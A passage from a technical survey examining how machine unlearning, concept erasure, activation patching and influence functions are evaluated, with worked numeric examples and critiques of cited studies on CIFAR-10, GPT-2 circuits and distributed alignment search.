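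Even a representation that is fully statistically independent of an attribute can still reveal it when combined with other information. Suppose the diagnosis and the attribute are independent fair bits, and the representation is their exclusive-or. The representation alone gives no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out the attribute exactly.

The usual audits can miss information that remains after erasure. A linear probe is guaranteed to score exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so that score is no evidence about new data. Another audit compares an attack on the erased representation with predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone, which here gives an AUROC of about 0.885. The attack scored lower, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues also found such leakage after LEACE in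 all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes.

Their version of LEACE instead equalises the means within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for pneumothorax had lost, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The benefit was therefore mainly a more useful representation. The guarantee still does not cover nonlinear attackers.

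A similar effect may explain an odd result in *LEACE*. After the researchers erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The erasure had equalised the average representations of women and men overall, but the gap compares women and men in the same profession.

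### The usual tests of unlearning

Training involves randomness, so the target of unlearning is a distribution of models. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal definition that applies the inequality of differential privacy to unlearning and retraining. No set of possible models may be much more likely to result from one process than from the other, with ε and δ setting the limits. Some methods can be proved to meet this definition, under assumptions that may fail for deep networks. Most researchers instead compare a few measurements of the unlearned model with those of a retrained model.

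Hsu and colleagues deleted half of the images of one class from CIFAR-10 and tested a range of unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to misclassify the deleted images. NegGrad+ combines this with ordinary training on the retained images. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the retained images and differ from them on the deleted ones. The table gives averages over three runs, and its third column is the share of deleted images that a membership inference attack failed to identify as training data.

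| Method | Error on deleted images | Attack failures | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 9.5% | 22.5% | 17 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.4% | 0% | 1 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 18.2% | 1 |
| SCRUB | 12.5% | 7.1% | Over 30 |

A retrained network still classifies most of the deleted images correctly because it has learned from similar ones, so the 61.4% error under gradient ascent is a sign of damage rather than of thorough forgetting. NegGrad+ comes close to retraining on the first two measures, but it relearned the deleted images in one epoch, while the retrained networks took about 17. The attack is also unreliable, since it classified 77.5% of the deleted images as training data for retrained networks that were never trained on them.

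Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found the same problems in models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions, used six unlearning methods, each at three strengths, to remove 100 of them, and compared the 234 results with reference models fine-tuned without those 100. The reference models still correctly answered 77% to 85% of the deleted questions, partly because some answers follow from the retained data. Strong updates pushed accuracy on the deleted questions far below that level and also ruined performance on the retained ones. Success at membership inference was not reliably related to how closely a model's accuracies matched the reference model's (correlation −0.14, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.06).

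Unlearned models could score like the retrained model and still differ from it internally. Of the 170 unlearned models that still worked well on the retained questions, 132 were closer than the original model to the retrained one in accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in their internal activations.

Khan and colleagues also found errors that would make any of these comparisons meaningless. The benchmark MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions, so a random split leaves copies of about half the deleted questions in the retained data. When prompts omitted the answer options, one lenient scoring rule gave a model 87% for the correct letters and 84% for wrong ones.

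*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on groups of records. Training on a group should make the network's outputs for its members statistically dependent on one another. The test splits 1,000 deleted images into two halves, measures the dependence between the outputs for each half, and checks whether it is closer to that of known training images or unseen ones. In networks retrained without the deleted images, 87% of the deleted groups resembled unseen data. The figure was 3% for an unlearning method called Unroll, although it had the same membership inference result as retraining.

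Zhang and colleagues conclude that Unroll would have passed existing measures. This slightly understates how useful accuracy was, since Unroll classified 99.2% of the deleted images correctly and the retrained networks 93.3%. But accuracy alone could not have separated Unroll from a method that trains on random labels, which got 98.6% right even though 84% of its deleted groups looked unseen. The new test is also uncertain. Another method, SalUn, scored 52% with a standard deviation of 22 points, and Zhang and colleagues say that the test may also pick up ordinary forgetting.

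### Traces inside the network

A network may stop giving an answer while its inner layers still represent what the answer depends on. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, call this *suppression* and reserve *deletion* for removing the relevant representations from every layer. They fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 and tested twelve methods for making it unlearn the class "bird".

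Their test tries to bring the class back. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, identifies the features specific to birds. For each bird image, the researchers compute those features in the original network and in the unlearned one, and set each feature to

unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value).

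They then run the remaining layers of the unlearned network. If the output is "bird" again, they conclude that the method had only suppressed the class. For eight of the twelve methods, accuracy on birds rose above 80% in at least one of the three layers they tested. Accuracy reached 100% with random labels and with SCRUB, but stayed at 0% with EU-K, which retrains the last layers from scratch.

One of the eight, however, was retraining the pretrained network without the bird images, and restoration still raised that network's accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the features for birds survive from pretraining. The test may also supply the answer itself, since it copies features from a network that recognises birds and exaggerates the difference tenfold. Either way, the restored answers cannot come from the deleted images. The 0% for EU-K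 is also hard to interpret, because that method leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and Hsu and colleagues, who also tested it, concluded that those layers still hold information about the deleted images. Since retraining fails the restoration test and EU-K passes it, the test does not measure how close a model is to a retrained one.

*RULER* (2026) directly compares the internal representations of unlearned and retrained networks. Cosma and Finke trained small networks on ten datasets of tabular records, deleted 1%, 5% or 10% of the records, and applied four unlearning methods. On average, all four methods passed the usual tests of accuracy and membership inference. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between each record's representation in the unlearned network and in the retrained one. Their main score is the average similarity for deleted records minus the median similarity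 for retained records, so it should be zero if unlearning has worked. It was negative in all twelve combinations of method and deletion size, and significantly so in ten.

The differences are only 0.0008 to 0.0047, and comparing one group's average with the other's median can produce a gap even when the groups are identical. For example, if the similarities in both groups are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97, the score is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. Cosma and Finke report that pairs of independently retrained networks reach zero. But when they used the average for both groups, the number of significant results on a simpler test fell from twelve to three, and five of the twelve gaps changed sign. Although the study is good evidence that the usual tests do not examine representations, it is weak evidence that these four methods left anything behind.

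The effects were larger in a network trained to classify faces by gender, when every photograph of certain people was deleted. A second score ranks how close each deleted image is to its nearest retained neighbour, with an expected value of 0.5. It was between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning, and no method brought it to 0.5. This score doesn't require a retrained network, which saves computation but makes the score hard to interpret. On the tabular data, the scores of retrained networks differed from 0.5 in much the same way as those of unlearned networks.

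Hsu and colleagues looked for traces in the neighbourhood of the deleted images. They add small random changes to an image and calculate

r = (share of altered copies the unlearned network gets right) / (share the retrained network gets right).

If the unlearned network recognises 90 of 100 copies and the retrained one recognises 60, the ratio r is 1.5, which the paper calls *residual knowledge*. When the copies differed from the originals by changes of size 0.03, more than 7% of the deleted CIFAR-10 images showed it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the paper's theorem that such disagreement is inevitable even for a certified method. The probability of disagreement that the theorem guarantees is very small, at most about 0.003% at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the theorem assumes that the two networks agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

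Their remedy trains the network to misclassify altered copies of the deleted images. This keeps r near 1 for very small changes and pushes it below 1 for larger ones. They consider values below 1 tolerable, although these also differ from what retraining would produce.

### Retraining as the reference

Networks retrained on the same data also differ from each other. In a smaller experiment by Hsu and colleagues, such networks misclassified 8.3% of the deleted images on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The 17 epochs that retrained networks needed to relearn the deleted CIFAR-10 images were also an average, with a standard deviation of almost 7. A difference of that size between an unlearned network and a single retrained one is not evidence that the unlearning failed.

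The residual knowledge ratio has no such baseline, because Hsu and colleagues define it as 1 for retraining. Suppose one retrained network recognises 80% of the altered copies of one image and 50% of another's, while a second retrained network recognises 50% and 80%. Dividing the first network's rates by the second's gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.625, which average 1.11. Two networks that were not trained on the deleted images would therefore appear to show residual knowledge.

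Comparisons of internal representations are even more sensitive. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves every output of a network unchanged, but it can turn the representation (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between those two is zero. Cosma and Finke therefore start the original and retrained networks from the same random weights. Khan and colleagues trained one original and one retrained model per setting, both with the same random seed. A second retrained model with a different seed might have been farther from the first retrained model than the original was. They say that their retrained model is not a gold standard, and that activation distance may partly reflect the size of an update.

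Traces of deleted data inside a model are more convincing when the same test finds clearly less in a model retrained without that data. Khan and colleagues ran one such test after training a model on several orderings of each question's answer options. Of the deleted ScienceQA questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. This is decent evidence that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, but it comes from one type of model and a single random seed, and the gap on MMBench was much smaller (9% compared with 7%).

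How much a trace matters also depends on why the developer deleted the data. If the developer was answering a request to remove personal data, unlearning has not failed just because a model retrained without the data can infer a fact from other sources. The same inference defeats the purpose if the aim is to stop people from obtaining dangerous information, so a retrained model is the wrong standard in that case. The risk also depends on how much of the model outsiders can see. Cosma and Finke found no exploitable risk for someone who sees only a classifier's answers, but warn that traces could help identify deleted records where a service shares its internal representations.

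## The causal effect of a model's components

A network can contain a trace of deleted data without using it. To find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour, researchers change parts of it and watch the output. Their main tool is *activation patching*, which replaces an internal value (an activation) with the value it had in another run. They usually want to know how much of the behaviour passes through one component. But the result also depends on the state of the rest of the network, and patching can put the network into a state that no input would produce.

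Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs, which are small neural networks, process each token separately. Both add their output to the stream, so information can bypass any one of them.

### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which components supply the answer, a researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".

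In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If "Rome" becomes less likely, the clean activation was necessary for the answer. In *denoising*, the researcher copies the activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If "Rome" becomes more likely, the clean activation was sufficient to restore the answer, at least partly. The researcher repeats this for every component. The effect on the output is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

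Let Y(i, j) be the output when the component has its value from prompt j and everything that bypasses it comes from prompt i, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0).

Researchers often treat the noising effect as the effect that flows through the component alone. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that denoising measures that quantity, with every route around the component held at its corrupted value. Noising, which is now the default, measures the same quantity plus an interaction with the rest of the network:

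interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

Two tiny networks show how large the interaction can be. Suppose components A and B each have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the output is A AND B, setting A to 0 on the clean prompt changes the output from 1 to 0, so the noising effect is 1. Setting A to 1 on the corrupted prompt changes nothing because B is still 0, so the denoising effect is 0. If the output is A OR B, setting A to 0 on the clean prompt changes nothing because B is still 1, so the noising effect is 0. Setting A to 1 on the corrupted prompt raises the output from 0 to 1, so the denoising effect is 1.

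| Output | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last network, where the contributions are added together, gives one answer. The AND network also shows a weakness in the target, because the effect through A alone is 0 even though the network cannot produce its answer without A.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

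The best-studied circuit, a set of components that carries out a task, is in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on its position, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

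As in the OR network, disabling one of two heads changes little if either can supply the name. Noising one head at a time therefore tends to miss both, and the 2023 study found the backups only by disabling heads in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their corrupted prompts used three different names instead of repeating one. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9.

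| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L3H0 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

L9H9 ranks 1st of the 144 heads by denoising but 12th by noising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

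But the OR network explains only some of these heads. If a head acts as a backup for the name movers, its noising effect should grow once they are disabled. This effect hardly changed for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, so their negative interactions probably come from other parts of the network. Two heads that resemble name movers less showed the clearest backup behaviour. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

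Denoising also has failures. Nine heads help the circuit detect the repeated name, and they work like the AND network. Restoring one of them in a prompt without a repeated name has almost no effect, because the heads that would use its signal lack the other inputs they require. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranks only one of them, L5H5, that high, at 19th.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it. The interaction is informative but ambiguous, because it is positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for the two heads that favour the wrong name, even though the two groups relate differently to the rest of the circuit. Telling the two groups apart required disabling pairs of heads.

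### Why similar prompts agree

The two measures sometimes give almost the same ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.996 across heads in GPT-2 small on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the name task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when the prompt used three different names. The correlation was lower still in some larger models, falling to 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium. The lowest value was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL, on a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one.

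The agreement comes from the size of the change. Suppose the output is A × B, and both values are 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. The noising effect of A is 4 − 2 = 2, and the denoising effect is 2 − 1 = 1. If the clean values are only 1.1, the two effects are 0.11 and 0.10. The interaction is the change in A times the change in B, so it shrinks faster than the effects themselves. In a general network, its size is at most

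(change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (curvature of the later layers),

where curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that this explains why a 2020 study of gender bias, whose prompts differed in a single pronoun, could assume that there was no interaction. The interaction is also zero in most of the small compiled networks that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods.

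Choosing similar prompts makes noising and denoising agree, but it also limits what patching can find, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find components that handle the person, but not components that recognise that the answer should be a country. In the name task, swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated. Noising then leaves L5H5 out of the top 26, although it ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. Close agreement between noising and denoising is therefore no evidence that the prompts were well chosen.

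### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs for each pair of prompts, and larger models have many more components. *Attribution patching* approximates the results with less compute. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, meaning the slope at its current value. One gradient calculation covers every component. A gradient from the clean run approximates noising, and one from the corrupted run approximates denoising, so researchers still have to choose between the two.

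The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole change. Suppose the output is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which levels off at 0 and 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.231. The slope at 0 gives an estimate of 0.250, and the slope at the midpoint gives 0.235. Moving x from 0 to 10 raises the output by 0.50. The estimates are now 2.5 from the slope at 0, 0.07 from the slope at the midpoint, and 0.0005 from the slope at 10. A component that has pushed the output onto a flat stretch can therefore look irrelevant.

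*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measured this kind of error at the *readout*, the last internal state before the output. Across thirteen models, the typical error of the estimate from the halfway slope ranged from 0.05% to 3.8% of the exact effect. The slope at the starting point gave errors about twice as large on test sets that contained every pair in both directions. The readout is an easy case because little computation follows it. A component in an early layer affects the output through many attention patterns, which can change abruptly, so its estimate should be checked against exact patching.

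### Scoring a whole circuit

After ranking components, researchers usually select some as the circuit, disable everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This measure is the circuit's *faithfulness*. The scores of single components may not predict it, because the effects of disabling components can interact. In the circuit for completing years, disabling one MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and disabling another lowered it by 0.52, but disabling both lowered it by 1.11. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million groups of two or more heads that could interact.

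In the name task, disabling the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is disabled. Their contribution to a faithfulness score therefore depends on what else the researcher has disabled.

The score also depends on how components are disabled. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three common choices: replacing an activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another prompt. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 5 on every prompt, the circuit adds 1, and the model answers correctly if the total exceeds 4. Replacing the component's output with zero makes the model fail on every prompt, but replacing it with its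 average, which is also 5, changes nothing. Zeroing therefore makes the component seem essential, although its output carries no information about the prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite earlier reports that faithfulness scores vary widely with the ablation method, the prompts and the data sample. In their study of the year task, replacing activations with averages gave an interaction of 0.134 between two MLPs, while replacing them with values from another prompt gave 0.087. The signs agreed for all six pairs of MLPs they tested, so in this small comparison the choice of replacement values affected the sizes of the interactions more than the conclusions.

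Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a score of this kind has no definite meaning until the researcher states which inputs and interventions it averages over. For example, a simplified model of a network may match the original when a test swaps each of its variables with probability 0.1, but not when the probability is 0.5.

Once the researcher has specified the inputs and interventions, ordinary statistics apply. Estimating a score between 0 and 1 to within ε at 95% confidence takes at most ln(40)/(2ε²) independent tests, or 738 for a margin of 0.05, if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. This calculation doesn't apply if researchers check the results as they go and stop when they like them. Asiaee provides separate intervals for that case, which hold at every step of testing, as does Li and colleagues' bound on unseen failures. Neither kind of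 interval helps researchers choose the right interventions.

### States that no input produces

Zeros and averages may also be values that the network never produces. A component that outputs −1 and 1 equally often has an average of 0, but the later layers may never have received a 0 during training. Using a value from another real prompt reduces this problem, but that value can still be new in combination with the rest of the network's state.

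Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that exhaustively patching single coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. Each of the three popular intervention methods they tested moved the network's states measurably away from their natural distribution.

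Some of these departures are harmless, such as when the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part of a state. Others activate pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, even though the output may still be exactly what the researcher expected. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. A patch that doesn't affect the final answer may still mislead someone studying the layers in between. Some experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. The restoration test that Jang and colleagues ran on unlearned networks exaggerated a difference tenfold.

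### A dormant pathway

The risk is greater when researchers search for the best place to intervene. A component can hold many kinds of information at once, so they often patch only along one direction in its activation space. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), they train the direction so that the patched model gives the answer they want.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network that copies its input to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the network's hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ would affect it but is always 0.

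Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5, but only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each unit to make up the difference of 4. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. This happens because h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ would affect the output but never varies, and patching along the diagonal uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

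Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that carries the repeated name's position (first or second) to the name movers. They used DAS to train one direction inside the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

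| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without the part the output ignores | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 128% | 63% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminates most of that direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine success for DAS.

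Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common. Information often passes through the residual stream from an early component to a late one, and every MLP in between receives it as input. The MLP in question has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Some of those dimensions will vary with the information, and some other direction can influence the output. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The same argument may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

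### The dispute over the evidence

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry will be common but object to calling it an illusion. They applied Makelov and colleagues' test to h₃, the unit that carries the information in the copying network. Patching h₃ from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but keeping only the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights respond to gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

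That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, it gives 5, but the corresponding part of the misleading diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

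Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4% of answers, while directions in their own work often succeeded about 85% of the time. A large percentage reduction in logit difference can also reflect a very small change in probability. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the logit difference without changing the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only produce one particular answer.

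The objection about factual recall is persuasive, but the one about flipped answers is less so. Several components usually share a task, and three that each removed half of the logit difference would together change the answer. Patching the whole MLP had no useful effect, so either the direction creates an effect that the network does not normally produce, or the MLP contains two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule out the second explanation, but they think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in so many layers.

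### When a part exceeds the whole

The last rows of the table are also odd, because even the direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why this happens and show that it is widespread.

Suppose patching changes a state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of movement along either axis. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between the change and the direction of steepest increase, at 22.5° to the first axis, moves the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The rest of the change, which is perpendicular to this direction, would lower the output by 0.21. As long as the output responds linearly, the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can raise the output more than the whole change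 does only if the other part lowers it.

If the output responds only to the second axis, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction raises the output by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again. More generally, if θ is the angle between the change in the state and the direction of steepest increase, the best single direction has

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of about 80° at the readout, which allows a direction with 3.3 times the whole effect.

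The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the readout in fourteen models. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 cases, and the one DAS found did so in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was between 1.6 and 3.0 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed for the effect of the whole state, the median result was within 3% of that target.

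In six smaller models, they also tested 18,221 internal locations. DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Much of the excess arose because the learned direction changed how strongly later tokens attended to the patched location.

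These results affect published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate information in language models, DAS has a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state. Its creators concluded that DAS consistently finds the most causally effective features. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the lead over whole-state patching to the objective. They also found that the published code passes two token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this, several simpler methods scored about as well as patching the whole state, while DAS still scored higher. Scores capped at 100% can hide the problem, because a direction with three times the whole effect gets the same score as one that matches it.

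Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect, since it requires no training and only a few extra runs. If a direction has an effect where the whole state has none, researchers should not conclude that the network uses that location. An effect that matches the whole state's is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training can aim for that value directly, and a direction can have an effect of the right size without carrying the information the researcher was looking for.

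## The causal effect of a training example

Activation patching changes part of a finished model. Developers also have a causal question about training: how would the model differ if they had left out one example? The answer could help them trace a harmful behaviour to its source in the data, or find examples that an attacker planted. For a training example z and a test input, the target quantity is

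(test loss after training without z) − (test loss after training on everything).

This difference is the *leave-one-out effect* of z. It is positive if z helped the model with the test input. Measuring it for every example would take a separate training run for each, so researchers usually estimate it with *influence functions*, a technique from robust statistics that needs only the finished model.

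### Predicting a removal from one model

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the technique to modern machine learning. Their formula for the effect of removing z is

(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where n is the number of training examples and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes its curvature. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. Removing z takes away its pull, so the parameters shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z). The shift is small where the curvature is steep, because there the other examples hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the test gradient turns the shift into a change in test loss.

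The formula can be checked by hand for the mean of nine zeros and one ten. The model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the best fit is the mean, θ = 1. Removing the ten lowers the mean to 0, so the true change is −1. The gradient for the ten is 1 − 10 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts a change of −9/10 = −0.9.

The prediction falls short because removing the ten also reduces the curvature by a tenth, but the formula uses the old value. Dividing −0.9 by the remaining curvature of 0.9 gives −1. For a mean of 1,000 numbers, the same error would be only 0.1%. Predictions of test loss can be less accurate. For a test value of 2, the loss rises from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5, but the formula predicts 0.9 because it treats the loss as a straight line.

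The match for the mean is good because the loss has one minimum, its curvature is the same everywhere, and θ is exactly at the minimum. Deep networks usually lack all three properties. They have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a positive constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the example, λ = 1 would halve the predicted change to −0.45.

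### From agreement to fragility

Koh and Liang compared their predictions with actual changes in loss. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the loss has a single minimum, the two matched closely for the 500 images with the largest predicted influence. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images.

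The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. Koh and Liang removed each image and continued training from the finished parameters instead of retraining the network from scratch, which favours a formula that assumes small changes. They also selected the images with the largest predicted effects, which tends to raise a correlation.

In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining neural networks, and called the estimates fragile. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divided the disagreement between the estimates and retraining into five parts. The *warm-start gap* is the difference between training from scratch and continuing from the finished model. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. The *non-convergence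 gap* arises because a model that stopped training early would keep changing even if no example were removed. The last two parts are the errors from using linear approximations and from inverting the curvature matrix approximately.

The warm-start gap can hide an example's entire effect. Suppose a model has two weights, and the first training example requires the first weight to be 1 while the second example requires the second weight to be 1. Training on both from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Retraining from (0, 0) without the second example would end at (1, 0), but continuing from (1, 1) without it would leave the weights at (1, 1). The influence formula also predicts no change, because the model fits the second example perfectly and that example's gradient is zero. The second example therefore gets a score of zero, even though it is the only reason the second weight moved from 0 to 1.

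Bae and colleagues trained several networks, then retrained each one 20 times, leaving out a different example each time. The first three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, and for most networks the other two errors were at least ten times smaller. The table shows how closely the influence scores' ranking of removed handwritten digits matched the rankings from three ways of computing the effect of removal.

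| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure is uncertain because it is based on 20 removals. For the multilayer perceptron, the ordinary correlation with retraining from scratch was −0.55 but the rank correlation was 0.01, so a few extreme values probably produced the negative figure. But the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

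### The proximal Bregman response function

The last column refers to the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues proposed as the quantity that influence functions really approximate. If θˢ stands for the finished model's parameters, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions f on the training data, including its prediction for z. D is a Bregman divergence. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions, and for the usual classification loss, it is the KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, with ε = 1/n corresponding to full removal. The third penalises changes to the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes a trained model adjusted to do worse on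 z while otherwise changing as little as possible, rather than a model that never saw z.

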